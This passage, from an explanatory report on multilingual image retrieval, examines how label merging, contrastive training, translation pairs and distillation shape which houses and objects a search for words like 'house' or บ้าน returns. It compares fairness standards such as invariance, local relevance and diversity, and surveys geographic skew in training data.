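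Gabled houses still come first because they make up all of the English photos and 30% of the Thai ones, so their share after equal weighting is (100% + 30%)/2 = 65%. With a single mean, the kind of house with more than half the weight always comes first. To bring stilt houses level, the Thai photos would need 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of the total weight. Above that, stilt houses would fill the first page for English speakers too, even though none of the English photos show them.

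Separate classes don't remove the problem either. A search of the Thai class shows all 70 stilt houses before any gabled houses, although 30% of the Thai photos show gabled houses.

A more flexible classifier could avoid some of this by storing two prototypes for "house", at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and scoring each picture by the nearer one. Both kinds of house would then score 1, and the search engine would need another rule to mix them on the page.

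SWAG's trained classifier learns how likely a label is for a given picture, rather than averaging pictures. An average depends on how common each kind of picture is under a label. In the example, every stilt house is labeled "house", so an ideal classifier would be as sure about stilt houses as about gabled ones, even though stilt houses make up only 7% of the class.

The problem gets worse if similar pictures carry other labels. Suppose the training data also includes 140 stilt houses tagged only "hut". Now only 70 of 210 stilt houses are labeled "house", so even an ideal classifier gives "house" a probability of one third for a stilt house, while the probability for a gabled house stays near 1. A real classifier may also do badly on stilt houses because it has seen so few. The calculation with means probably exaggerates the harm to a system like SWAG, but inconsistent labels can still cause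 much of that harm.

### What merging buys and what it costs

Merging makes labels less noisy. Singh and colleagues' rules combine synonyms and remove hashtags that don't describe the photo, such as #repost. But a longer list can work slightly better. In a trial with 100 million photos, expanding the list from 17,000 to 27,000 hashtags raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 77.0%.

Merging labels also gives rare languages more examples. In Open Images, a class counts as trainable if people have confirmed at least 100 training pictures of it, and even with a single list for all languages, only 9,668 of the 20,638 classes qualify. Splitting them by language would leave many more classes short of pictures. The Thai class in the invented example would only just pass, and a model would have almost nothing to learn from in a language with five photos of houses. With a merged class, a speaker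 of that language might get foreign houses in a search, which is more useful than getting unrelated pictures.

A third benefit is that results become comparable. SWAG's classes and ImageNet's both come from WordNet, so Singh and colleagues could match one list to the other. After a correction for how common the classes were, their best model correctly named 75.3% of ImageNet photos without having trained on that dataset.

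Babel-ImageNet allows a similar comparison between languages. Geigle and colleagues tested mSigLIP, a multilingual model from Google, on up to 100 classes per language. Its accuracy averaged 94% in English, 76% in the 16 languages with the most class names and 17% in the 17 languages with the fewest. The model is now old, but the gap is easy to interpret because the classes for every language come from the same list. The scores are also relevant to search. Across models and languages, they correlated with success at finding the right picture for a caption, with coefficients between 0.66 and 0.75 depending on the test.

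These problems mostly affect people whose pictures or words are in the minority. Their prototype may rank at the bottom of the results, as the stilt houses do. Words outside the list are dropped, including names for things that English WordNet lacks, such as the siheyuan, and words in another script, such as #บ้าน. Other words are assigned the wrong sense, as #pan is. More data alone doesn't fix these problems, because the same rules apply to every new photo.

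Whether the trade is worthwhile probably depends on how well a model already handles a language. Geigle and colleagues tested this with cross-lingual alignment, the looser kind of normalisation. They added a separate small trainable component for each language to OpenCLIP, an open model trained on web captions in many languages. They trained each component to bring the embeddings of translated captions close to those of the English originals. Accuracy on Babel-ImageNet rose from 3.1% to 38.7% in Sinhala and from 24.4% to 47.6% in Xhosa, but fell from 47.8% to 45.9% in German and from 40.9% to 33.6% in Chinese.

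The researchers suggest that in German and Chinese, the English embeddings replaced better knowledge that the model already had. The gain in Sinhala may also have a drawback. Tests on ImageNet's pictures can show that the model now recognises more Sinhala words, but not whether its representation of a house has become more English.

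## What does a model learn when captions keep their own languages?

A dual encoder needs no list of classes, so its builders can keep the Thai word บ้าน and the English word "house" separate. Without further training, the model associates each word with the images that appear beside it on web pages in its own language, and those images determine how close together it places the two words. Many builders add training that moves translations closer together, and some train the model to match every other language to English.

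### A batch of three pairs

The usual method is contrastive training. The software takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both encoders so that each picture lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Suppose that a batch holds a brick house captioned "house", a stilt house captioned บ้าน and a train captioned "train", with these cosine similarities:

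| Picture | "house" | บ้าน | "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick house | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Stilt house | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Train | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, the loss for picture *i* in a batch of *n* pairs is

lossᵢ = −log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ₁/τ) + exp(*s*ᵢ₂/τ) + … + exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ))].

The temperature, τ, controls how much a small gap in similarity matters. With τ = 0.1, the fraction for the brick house is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶ + e⁰) = 2,981/3,385 ≈ 0.88. The model in effect gives the right caption a probability of 88%, and the loss is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.127. The stilt house has the same loss and the train has almost none, so the average is 0.085. The software also computes the loss from captions to pictures, which is the same here because the table is symmetric.

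Nearly all of this loss comes from the two houses. The model can reduce it by moving บ้าน away from the brick house and "house" away from the stilt house. If those two similarities fell from 0.60 to 0.40, the average loss would drop to 0.013. But a brick house is also a บ้าน, and contrastive training treats every caption from another pair as wrong, even if it is true of the picture.

Over billions of pairs, many of these mistakes cancel out. Whenever a Thai website captions a picture of a brick house with บ้าน, training pulls the word and the picture back together. The word ends up near the pictures it accompanies more often than chance would predict. Since most Thai captions come from Thai web pages, those pictures show the kinds of houses that appear on Thai websites.

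In theory, a perfectly trained model ranks pictures for a query by how much more common they are under that caption than in the data as a whole. This can bias results toward pictures that are distinctive of a caption but not the most common under it. Suppose that 900 photos captioned "house" all show brick houses, while 100 photos captioned บ้าน show 70 brick houses and 30 stilt houses. Stilt houses make up 30% of the Thai-captioned photos but only 3% of all the photos, a ratio of 10. For brick houses the ratio is 70% to 97%, or about 0.7. A search for บ้าน would therefore rank every stilt house above every brick one, although most of the Thai-captioned photos show brick houses.

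This is the opposite of the result when a class was the average of its pictures, where the more common kind of house came first. Real models only approximate the theory, but keeping the languages separate could plausibly exaggerate a culture's distinctive features. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) warns of a similar risk, that systems adapted to local cultures may show some regions only through traditional imagery.

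### Shared pictures connect two languages

*Large-Scale Bilingual Language-Image Contrastive Learning* (Ko and Gu, 2022) describes KELIP, a model trained at the South Korean internet company Naver. Ko and Gu used 708 million Korean image-text pairs, mostly from Korean websites and other public sources, and 476 million English ones. They did not machine-translate any captions, because translation changes the words but not the pictures. A Korean caption translated from English would still connect the Korean word for "breakfast" with eggs, bread and bacon.

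KELIP's training did not specify which Korean words matched which English ones. Even so, in the examples Ko and Gu tested, each text was closest to its own translation. Their explanation is that training moves both the English and Korean words for "apple" toward photos of apples, so the two words end up near each other.

If that is right, words that go with the same pictures in both languages, such as "apple", should lie very close to their translations, and words that go with different pictures should lie further from theirs. That would be useful in a search engine, because how much each word is normalised would depend on the data. But Ko and Gu checked only a small set of words and sentences, and their test compared each translation only with unrelated texts, so it can't show how far apart "house" and its Korean equivalent are.

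Their evidence for cultural differences is weaker still. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise step by step, and they used KELIP to steer one towards images that KELIP scored highly for a prompt. The English prompt for "ghost" produced a floating white sheet with two black holes, and the Korean one produced a figure with long hair and a white dress. "Goblin" produced a green monster with large ears in English and a bearded creature with horns in Korean. Meals looked like bread and salad when the prompt was in English and included rice when it was in Korean.

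These are generated pictures in a single figure, with one image per prompt in each language. The diffusion model may have added its own biases, and nobody counted how often the differences appeared. Some prompts, such as "traditional wedding", were also almost certain to produce a difference. The Korean for "goblin" is presumably 도깨비 (*dokkaebi*), a creature from Korean folklore that only loosely matches a European goblin, so those pictures may differ because the two words cover different creatures, rather than because each language has a different typical image of the same one. Ko and Gu searched a collection of 99 million images in a different experiment. Searching it for "breakfast" in both languages and counting the bowls of rice would have been much more convincing.

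Training on original captions also did not make KELIP equally accurate in both languages. It classified 38.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the labels translated into Korean, compared with 62.6% in English, although it was trained on more Korean image-caption pairs than English ones. Part of the gap probably comes from ImageNet's English-centred classes, since KELIP scored 57.7% on a private set of web images with 428 Korean labels. KELIP was still far more accurate in Korean than CLIP, which scored 0.4% on the translated ImageNet test and 2.5% on the private set.

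### Facebook's plan for multilingual hashtags

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed using text to connect the languages. The researchers searched Flickr for English nouns and their Hindi translations. The top results for "wedding" and शादी looked clearly different, as did those for "spices" and मसाले, though the researchers published only samples from the search results and no counts. They concluded that collecting training images through English words alone would miss part of what the words mean elsewhere.

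Facebook AI (2019) then announced a plan to train an image model on hashtags in hundreds of languages. Engineers would first compute an embedding for each hashtag from text, placing all the languages in one space, and then train the model to predict a hashtag's embedding from its photo. The word embeddings were probably similar to those in *Under the hood multilingual embeddings*, which describes how Facebook trained separate embeddings for each language on text from Facebook and Wikipedia, then used dictionaries to project them all into the English space.

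Under this plan, a photo tagged only #บ้าน would enter the training data without anyone mapping the hashtag to an English class. To see the effect on search, suppose the embedding of "house" is (0.8, 0.6), the embedding of บ้าน is (0.6, 0.8), and the image model predicts its targets perfectly. Photos of brick houses tagged in English then have a similarity of 1.00 to "house", and photos of stilt houses tagged in Thai have 0.96.

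Both kinds of house would rank far above trains, so a search for "house" would now include stilt houses. But they would still rank below all the brick houses, so they would never appear on the first page of results from an index with thousands of brick houses. The gap of 0.04 would come from differences in how people write about houses in the two languages, not from the pictures. As with Thompson and colleagues' scores for "dog", those differences may have little to do with how the things look.

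The announcement gave no results for the plan. DeVries and colleagues cautioned that multilingual embeddings might not be enough to solve the problem. Three years later, Meta's SWAG models still used English hashtags.

### Translation pairs in MURAL

MURAL, the Google model from 2021, learns from captions in their original languages and from translations at the same time. Jain and Yang give its loss as

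loss = *w*₁ × (image-to-text + text-to-image) + *w*₂ × (left-to-right + right-to-left).

The first bracket is the contrastive loss from the batch of three, in both directions. The second applies the same idea to pairs of sentences, so each sentence has to be closer to its translation than to the other sentences in the batch. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the balance between the two, and the researchers gave the images more weight.

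More than half of the 1.8 billion image-text pairs have English captions, while the 6 billion translation pairs are spread more evenly, with up to 100 million per language. The translations most helped languages with fewer captions. On one retrieval test, the Czech score rose from 47.9 to 64.6, while the English score fell from 83.3 to 82.4.

This method is in some tension with the example Jain and Yang use to introduce it, "wedding" and शादी. If Hindi captions mostly accompany pictures of Indian weddings, the image loss will move शादी towards those pictures. But the translation loss treats the two words as a matching pair and pulls them back together.

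After the shared text encoder, MURAL has two small layers, one that prepares text for comparison with images and another that prepares it for comparison with translations. "Wedding" and शादी can therefore have almost identical representations for translation but different ones for image search. MURAL's retrieval tests measure whether the model finds the one image that belongs to a caption, so they do not show how far apart the two words' image-search representations are.

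A plot of MURAL's text embeddings hints that the pictures have some influence. In a model trained only on text, languages clustered by family. In MURAL, Romanian lay closer to its Slavic neighbours Bulgarian and Macedonian, and Finnish and Estonian also moved towards the Slavic languages. Jain and Yang connect this to contact between neighbouring peoples. It could also mean that neighbours put similar pictures on their websites, but a plot of 35 languages isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

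### Copying an English teacher

The cheapest way to add languages to CLIP uses no images at all. Carlsson, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-lingual and Multilingual CLIP*, kept CLIP's English text encoder as a fixed "teacher" and trained a multilingual "student" to reproduce its output:

1. The software translates an English caption *X* into another language, giving *X*\*.
2. The teacher turns *X* into an embedding *E*ᴛ.
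3. The student turns *X*\* into an embedding *E*ₛ.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the mean squared error between the two.

For embeddings with *d* numbers, the loss is

MSE(*E*ᴛ, *E*ₛ) = (1/*d*) × [(*E*ᴛ₁ − *E*ₛ₁)² + … + (*E*ᴛ*d* − *E*ₛ*d*)²].

If the teacher puts "house" at (4, 3) and the student puts บ้าน at (3.8, 3.2), the loss is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04, compared with 0 for a perfect copy.

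Searches pair the student's text encoder with CLIP's original image encoder. The student trained on about 3.4 million captions translated into 68 languages, while the original CLIP processed 12.8 billion image-text samples. Even with far less training, on one test the chance that the right image appeared in the top ten for a Japanese caption rose from 14% to 83%.

But consider what perfect copying would do to a search. If the student gives บ้าน exactly the teacher's embedding for "house", then for every picture *v*,

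cos(student(บ้าน), *v*) = cos(teacher("house"), *v*).

Every picture gets the same score for both queries, so both return the same pictures in the same order. Adding a million Thai photographs to the index would change both lists in the same way. The result is the same as translating the query into English before searching, which Jain and Yang used as a baseline.

Real copies are imperfect, but the size of the error limits how far the scores can differ. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity *c*, no picture's score can change by more than √(2 − 2*c*):

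| Similarity between student and teacher | Largest possible change in a picture's score |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 |
| 0.990 | 0.141 |
| 0.960 | 0.283 |

Even a change of 0.045 can reorder a results page, because the best pictures for a query often have very similar scores. The pages for "house" and บ้าน might then show different houses. The student has never seen a Thai house labelled in Thai, so it cannot have learned these differences from its training, and they are copying errors. Someone comparing the pages might still conclude that the model knows something about Thailand.

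Some of these errors have a pattern. A translator may turn both "house" and "home" into บ้าน, which gives the student two targets for one word. Mean squared error is lowest at the average of the targets, so the student will place บ้าน somewhere between "house" and "home". That is a reasonable position for the Thai word, but the nearest pictures are still those CLIP learned to associate with the two English words. Because all the training captions were first written in English, words such as *yalı* are unlikely to appear in them.

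Several later methods vary the copying. *C2KD* (2022), a method for video search, trains the scores for captions in other languages to resemble the scores for their English translations, on the grounds that English scores are usually the most accurate. It thus aims directly at the same ranking as in English. *AltCLIP* (2022) first copies CLIP in English and Chinese, then adds contrastive training with pictures, which can move the words away from their copied positions. *uCLIP* (2025) freezes CLIP's image encoder and an existing multilingual text encoder and trains only the small layers that connect them. Its tests cover Czech, Finnish, Croatian, Hungarian and Romanian.

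Training on images does not by itself avoid the problem. *Vision-Grounded Semantic Learning and Alignment for Scalable Multilingual Text-Based Person Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes methods that connect languages through English text from those that connect them through shared images. In the second group, builders often translate the captions of an English dataset and train on the original pictures. The Thai caption บ้าน ("house") is then paired with whatever house an English speaker labelled, and contrastive training ties the word to that house as firmly as copying would.

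The usual tests do little to discourage this. Manea and Libovický reviewed 23 benchmarks for multilingual models of text and images and found that two thirds relied on translation. *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (2025), which tries to improve on Multilingual CLIP, uses one such test, with 2,000 images and parallel captions in eight languages. Each caption has the same correct image in every language, so a perfect copy of a perfect English model would score 100%.

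### What current encoders do

Geigle and colleagues divide multilingual versions of CLIP into those trained from scratch and those distilled from English models, meaning trained to copy them. The most prominent general-purpose encoders of 2025 were trained from scratch.

Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 learned from a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues added no loss for translation pairs (*SigLIP 2*, 2025), so the languages have to connect through pictures and a shared text encoder. The model uses a different form of contrastive training, which classifies each combination of picture and caption separately as a match or not. The batch of three therefore requires nine yes-or-no decisions, of which three should be "yes", and the brick house paired with บ้าน still counts as a "no".

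The captions in SigLIP 2's training data keep their own languages, but most are in English. The researchers took 90% of the pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, to balance English performance against multilingual performance. Roughly 4 billion of the 40 billion examples in the main training run therefore came from non-English pages. That is a lot of data in total, but many smaller languages must have had very little. For those languages, the model may have learned where to place a word mainly from its resemblance to words in better-covered languages.

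Other languages have a much larger share of the data in Meta's MetaCLIP 2, where English captions make up 44% of the pairs. Chuang and colleagues also avoided distillation, arguing that distilled models carry over the bias of the English CLIP they copy. They set each language's limit on common concepts so that about 6% of matches come from rare concepts, the same share as in OpenAI's English data. They made each batch 2.3 times as large (1/0.44 ≈ 2.3) to keep the number of English pairs the same while adding pairs in other languages.

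Neither recipe ensures that a search for บ้าน returns Thai houses. With both, the results depend on the pictures on Thai pages and on how much the model transfers from other languages. In a review of 33 models, Manea and Libovický similarly find that training can push languages towards the same representation, but that sensitivity to cultural differences depends on diverse data.

Retrieval models built on large language models are harder to classify. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which already processes text and images in more than 30 languages. The embedding model passes a query or a picture through this network and uses the state at the final position as the embedding. Search then uses cosine similarity, as in CLIP. In January 2026, the larger version ranked first on a broad benchmark for search across images, video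 and documents.

Much of its training text was written by a larger Qwen model rather than taken from web pages. For each picture, that model wrote a description and then a matching search query. An existing embedding model checked the results, and the software dropped any query for which no matching item scored above a threshold. A photo of a house that both older models recognise poorly could therefore get a vague query or be dropped, much as correctly captioned Thai photos can be dropped from web datasets. The images that a search for บ้าน returns depend on what Qwen3-VL had already learned about the word and how much the later training changed that.

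A second model, the reranker, can then reorder the best candidates. It reads the query and a candidate together and estimates the probability that they match. This should help with complicated queries, but a brick house and a stilt house both correctly match บ้าน, so the instruction to judge relevance gives no clear reason to prefer either.

Training on translations has also returned in this newer generation of models. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes models that find pages in document collections, trained partly on queries that a large language model translated into other languages. Each translated query is paired with the same page as the original. This usually suits document search, since someone who asks in Spanish about a table in a French report needs the same table as someone who asks in English. But a query like "house" has no single correct result, and training of this kind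 would carry one language's choice of pictures over to the others.

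## What would an unbiased answer to the query "house" look like?

Whether a page of house pictures is biased depends on what it ought to show. Some people who build and test search systems want invariance, meaning the language of the query should not affect the results. Others want local relevance, so that someone searching in Thai sees the kinds of houses found in Thailand. A third standard is diversity, which means showing everyone houses from many places.

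Manea and Libovický call invariance "language neutrality" and discuss local relevance as part of "cultural awareness". They argue that the two often conflict but come from the same commitment to fairness. A picture of a dog matches the word for "dog" in every language, so no language should get worse results. But a German speaker may imagine a typical home with a tiled gable roof and potted geraniums, and it would be unfair to impose that idea of a home on everyone else.

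### Who uses which standard

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations*, turned invariance into a formula. For a text *T* and its equivalent *T*′ in another language, they require that

|*S*(*I*, *T*) − *S*(*I*, *T*′)| ≤ α × |*t* − *t*′|,

where *S* is the similarity between a text and picture *I*, and |*t* − *t*′| is the distance between the embeddings of the two texts. A smaller α means more equal treatment.

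This requirement is weaker than it looks, because it allows the scores to differ more when the model places the two texts further apart. In the earlier example, the model puts "house" at (4, 3) and บ้าน at (3, 4). These points are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so α = 0.2 allows the scores to differ by up to 0.28. They differ by 0.20 for each house and 0.28 for the train, so the model passes even though it ranks the brick house first for one word and the stilt house first for the other.

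Tests of Multilingual CLIP showed a similar problem. With German captions translated from English, the model matched 50.4% of pictures correctly in English and 45.6% in German. With captions that German speakers wrote while looking at the pictures, the figures were 59.2% and 36.3%. The measured α was about the same in both cases, although the gap between the languages grew from 5 points to 23.

Saengsukhiran and colleagues use a looser kind of invariance, in which a house from any country is a correct answer to บ้าน. They deliberately left out pictures that match both the word and the culture of the query's language, so their test doesn't penalise a model for preferring Thai houses to American ones.

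Commercial search engines give more weight to local relevance, based on the user's location and language. But the examples Google gives users, such as "pizza near me", are mostly searches for something nearby, and a person who types "house" may not be looking for one nearby.

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) showed computer-generated pictures of ten common things, including houses, to 540 participants in 27 countries. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected what they saw around them. When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39 overall, 3.35 in the United States and 1.95 in Japan. Naming the participant's country raised the overall average to 3.49. Researchers could measure the local relevance of search results in the same way.

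*From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024) measures diversity by how evenly the top results are spread across countries. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) defines diversity more broadly, as closeness to a target mix of socially important groups, such as genders or skin colours, and someone has to choose that target.

### Four pages for one Thai query

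Suppose someone searches for บ้าน and could get any of four pages of ten results. Suppose also that the English query "house" returns page A.

| Page | Results | Houses | Thai houses | Entropy of countries among the houses | Pictures shared with the English page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 US houses, 1 Thai house | 100% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| B | 9 Thai houses, 1 US house | 100% | 90% | 0.47 bits | at most 2 |
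| C | 10 houses from 10 countries, 1 of them Thai | 100% | 10% | 3.32 bits | at most 2 |
| D | 6 Thai houses, 4 Thai temples | 60% | 60% | 0 bits | at most 1 |

Entropy measures how evenly the houses are spread across countries. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the countries' shares, then

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

For page A this is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. It is 0 when all the houses come from one country, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 when ten countries have one house each.

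Pages A and B tie on diversity but are opposites on local relevance. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it is the same whether the nine houses are American or Thai. A Thai user could not tell from an audit that reported only entropy whether the page had nine Thai houses or one.

Local relevance can also give a high score to a page with wrong results. Page D scores higher than page C because it has six times as many Thai houses, although four of its results are not houses. If the auditor counted Thai pictures instead of Thai houses, page D would even score higher than page B, by 100% to 90%. Any of these standards therefore needs a separate check that the results show houses.

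Under strict invariance, page A is best only because the English search returned it. If the English search had returned page B, page B would be best. Invariance requires the two pages to match but doesn't specify what they should contain.

Page C has the highest entropy, but equal shares for countries are only one possible target. If shares matched world population instead, India and China would fill three or four of the ten places, and a Thai house would appear on fewer than one page in ten. Entropy also does not account for what the houses look like, so ten nearly identical suburban villas from ten countries would score 3.32 bits.

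### One language in many countries

Local relevance is easier to define for Thai than for Spanish, because most Thai speakers live in Thailand. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. The query *casa* could come from just as many places, and it could also be Italian or Portuguese. A model that receives only this word has to give everyone the same pictures. Most of them will probably come from the countries with the most web pages, and a Bolivian may find the houses they show nearly as unfamiliar as American ones.

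Arabic and English raise the same problem, since a search for "house" may come from Lagos, Delhi or Sydney. Google uses the searcher's location to work out which language they want when several languages spell a word the same way, such as "taxi". A search engine could also use location to choose between showing Bolivian and Spanish houses.

But location and language can conflict. When a Thai speaker in Los Angeles types บ้าน, the language suggests Thai houses and the location suggests Californian ones. The person may want somewhere to rent or may miss home, and neither signal shows which. Page A or page C would avoid guessing, but only by ignoring the information the engine has about the user.

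A pupil in Bangkok with homework on houses around the world has the opposite problem. Page B has the highest local relevance but is nearly useless for this homework. Google's *See results for a different country* explains how to switch the search region, which helps if the pupil has already chosen a country. Page C is the best starting point, but each of its pictures has to represent a whole country. A single igloo, for example, would give a poor idea of how Canadians live.

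### Local results that repeat a stereotype

Page B might show nine wooden houses on stilts to someone who lives in a Bangkok tower block and still score 90% on local relevance. Mitchell and colleagues propose a measure called inclusion that could detect this mismatch. It runs from −1, when users find a picture stereotypical, to 1, when they feel well represented. If this person gave every stilt house −1 and the American house 0, the page's average would be −0.9.

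In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found such patterns in 160,000 pictures from four image generators. The prompts named a thing and a country, as in "a photo of a house in Nigeria". In one generator's pictures of Egyptian houses, 99% of the houses were stone. A vision-language model rated affluence on a five-point scale. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of local people in 14 countries (a correlation of 0.76), but Nigeria was not among them.

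The researchers also measured variety within each country. For a feature with *k* possible values, their score is

diversity = (e^*H* − 1) / (*k* − 1),

where *H* is the entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose that the nine Thai houses on page B can be stilt houses, shophouses or modern detached houses. The score is 0 if all nine are on stilts, 0.49 if the split is seven, one and one, and 1 if there are three of each. The entropy of countries is 0.47 bits in all three cases.

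The right mix of rich and poor houses is less clear. The researchers asked whether an ideal set should look affluent and well kept or show the full range of conditions, and they chose the full range. The image generator FLUX.1, for example, produced the richest-looking houses, with an average affluence of 3.82, but they looked very similar to each other. However, the score is highest when all five levels of affluence are equally common, and few countries have as many luxury homes as ordinary ones.

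### Faces, skin colour and poverty under "child"

A search for "child" can be biased in more ways than a search for "house", because the pictures show people. Ten boys from ten countries would score 3.32 bits, the same as page C, and nine Thai boys would score 90% on local relevance. Neither score measures gender or skin colour, so an auditor would have to measure those separately.

Even separate measures can miss a stereotype that links two features. Suppose a page shows eight children, four with light skin and four with dark skin, and four of the eight live in visible poverty. Skin colour and poverty each have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. But the four poor children may all be the ones with dark skin. To detect this, the auditor has to calculate the entropy of the combinations, which is 1 bit in that case and would be 2 bits if each of the four combinations appeared twice.

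Mitchell and colleagues give a similar example for "construction worker". In their pictures, the men appear on realistic modern building sites, while the women appear as toys, in clip art or in nostalgic historical images. The page would look balanced if one only counted how many women it shows.

Strict invariance across languages doesn't solve this, because it would copy a stereotyped English results page into every other language. Invariance may also hold for pictures of some children and not others. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy gaps between racial, gender and age groups varied with the language of the text.

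### Language and country as stand-ins for culture

Measuring local relevance requires deciding who counts as local. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and found that dataset builders rely more on coarse stand-ins for culture, such as languages or countries, than on established social science theories.

Many researchers are uneasy about this. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the limitations stated in 57 earlier papers. Of these papers, 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture, and about 37% openly questioned their chosen stand-in. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises benchmarks that treat each country as a single culture or equate Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". Such benchmarks hide ethnic and religious differences and overlook people who live abroad.

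Researchers who use these stand-ins mostly accept the criticism but see no practical alternative. Saengsukhiran and colleagues call country a "necessary choice for tractability". Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, say they assume common ground within each country. They chose 11 countries from different cultural groups in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* defends using language because every query is written in one, while users rarely state the rest of their background. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls the stand-ins "partial windows" on culture.

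In the 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues, more than half of the participants in 19 of the 27 countries gave the same rating on average, compared with 20% if they had answered at random. Agreement was 81% for flags, which are national by definition, but only 41% for kitchens. Country therefore seems to be a useful but rough guide to domestic interiors. These figures may be too high, because people who do paid tasks online are probably more alike than their compatriots in general.

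Recording more than one feature would help. *CVQA* (2024), a set of questions about pictures, labels each question with a country and a language, although its authors acknowledge that the location labels are no finer than whole countries. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used these labels to pool CVQA's questions by country for India and Indonesia and by language for Spanish.

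Zhou and colleagues argue instead that developers should first name an application's audience and task, then choose the differences that matter for it. For a health chatbot, these might be differences in medical knowledge rather than nationality. For pictures of houses, whether a house is in the city or the countryside may matter as much as whether it is in Thailand or Laos.

### Which standard suits which search

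Invariance suits searches with a definite set of right answers. Someone searching a museum's archive for every photograph of a house should find the same ones whether they type บ้าน or "house". Invariance is also a sensible standard for testing whether a model understands Thai at all.

Locally relevant results are more useful to someone choosing a roof for a house in Chiang Mai, or to a publisher illustrating a first picture dictionary for Thai children. Diverse results work better for encyclopaedias, the pupil's homework and training a model that people will use in many countries.

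A one-word query rarely reveals its purpose, so a search engine's builders might prefer a mixture. If a Thai user saw six Thai houses and one from each of four other countries, the results would have 60% local relevance and an entropy of 1.77 bits. An American would see six American houses and four from elsewhere. This fails strict invariance because the two users would get mostly different pictures, but the engine would be applying the same rule to both.

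## Whose homes and household objects does an English label find?

Even if everyone searched in English, some people's homes would be harder to find than others'. A model learns what "house" and "stove" look like from its training pictures, so it is likely to do worse on homes that rarely appear in them. Researchers have tested this mainly by keeping the label in English and comparing results across countries and household incomes.

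### Where the training pictures come from

Few web pictures come with a reliable record of where they were taken. DeVries and colleagues could locate some of the pictures in the ImageNet, Open Images and COCO datasets because they came from Flickr, which stores locations for part of its collection. All three datasets had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations.

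For larger web datasets, researchers have to rely on captions. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, sampled up to a million English captions per word from each of three datasets, using 20 words such as "house", "kitchen" and "road". A language model picked out any place names, looked them up in a geographic database and chose the most likely country. A classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the thing named, since a caption containing "house" may belong to a portrait of the people inside.

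Of the captions that named a place, 48% named one in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Only 3.8% named one in Africa and 1.8% one in South America. Countries with larger economies tended to have a larger share of the captions, with a correlation of 0.82 across all the words.

"House" was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28 in the largest dataset, but its captions didn't match the distribution of real houses either. In 47.5% of countries, the country's share of house captions was less than two thirds of its share of the world's houses. In another 14.5%, it was more than one and a half times that share.

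These figures leave out captions that name no place. Depending on the dataset, such captions made up 37% to 61% of those for "house" and more than 80% of those for "kitchen". People probably name the country less often when they write for others who live there, so the true American share could be higher.

Nayeem and Rafiei (*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, 2026) used a simpler method, matching captions and other attached text against lists of countries, nationalities and cities. The United States came first in four of their five collections, with 14% to 21% of the records they could locate. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%. Basu and Bahl's team found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top of CC12M, so a country's exact share depends a good deal on the method. Both teams found a strong link between a country's share and the size of its economy. Both counted places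 mentioned in the text, which may differ from where the picture was taken.

Changing the language of the captions changes which countries appear. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share was 1.8% in English captions but 26.4% in Spanish ones. In a similar comparison of Wikipedia text by Nayeem and Rafiei, the United States' share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a balanced mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. But the ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the located records in that mixture. Adding these languages seems to shift coverage from the United States to other rich countries more than to poor ones, as one might expect, since three of the four are spoken mainly in rich countries.

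### The 2019 audit of commercial services

DeVries and colleagues did an early study of how this imbalance might affect the recognition of household objects. In February 2019, they tested image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with one research model. The pictures, from Dollar Street, showed 117 kinds of item in 264 homes across 54 countries. For each picture, people checked whether any of a system's top five labels matched the item.

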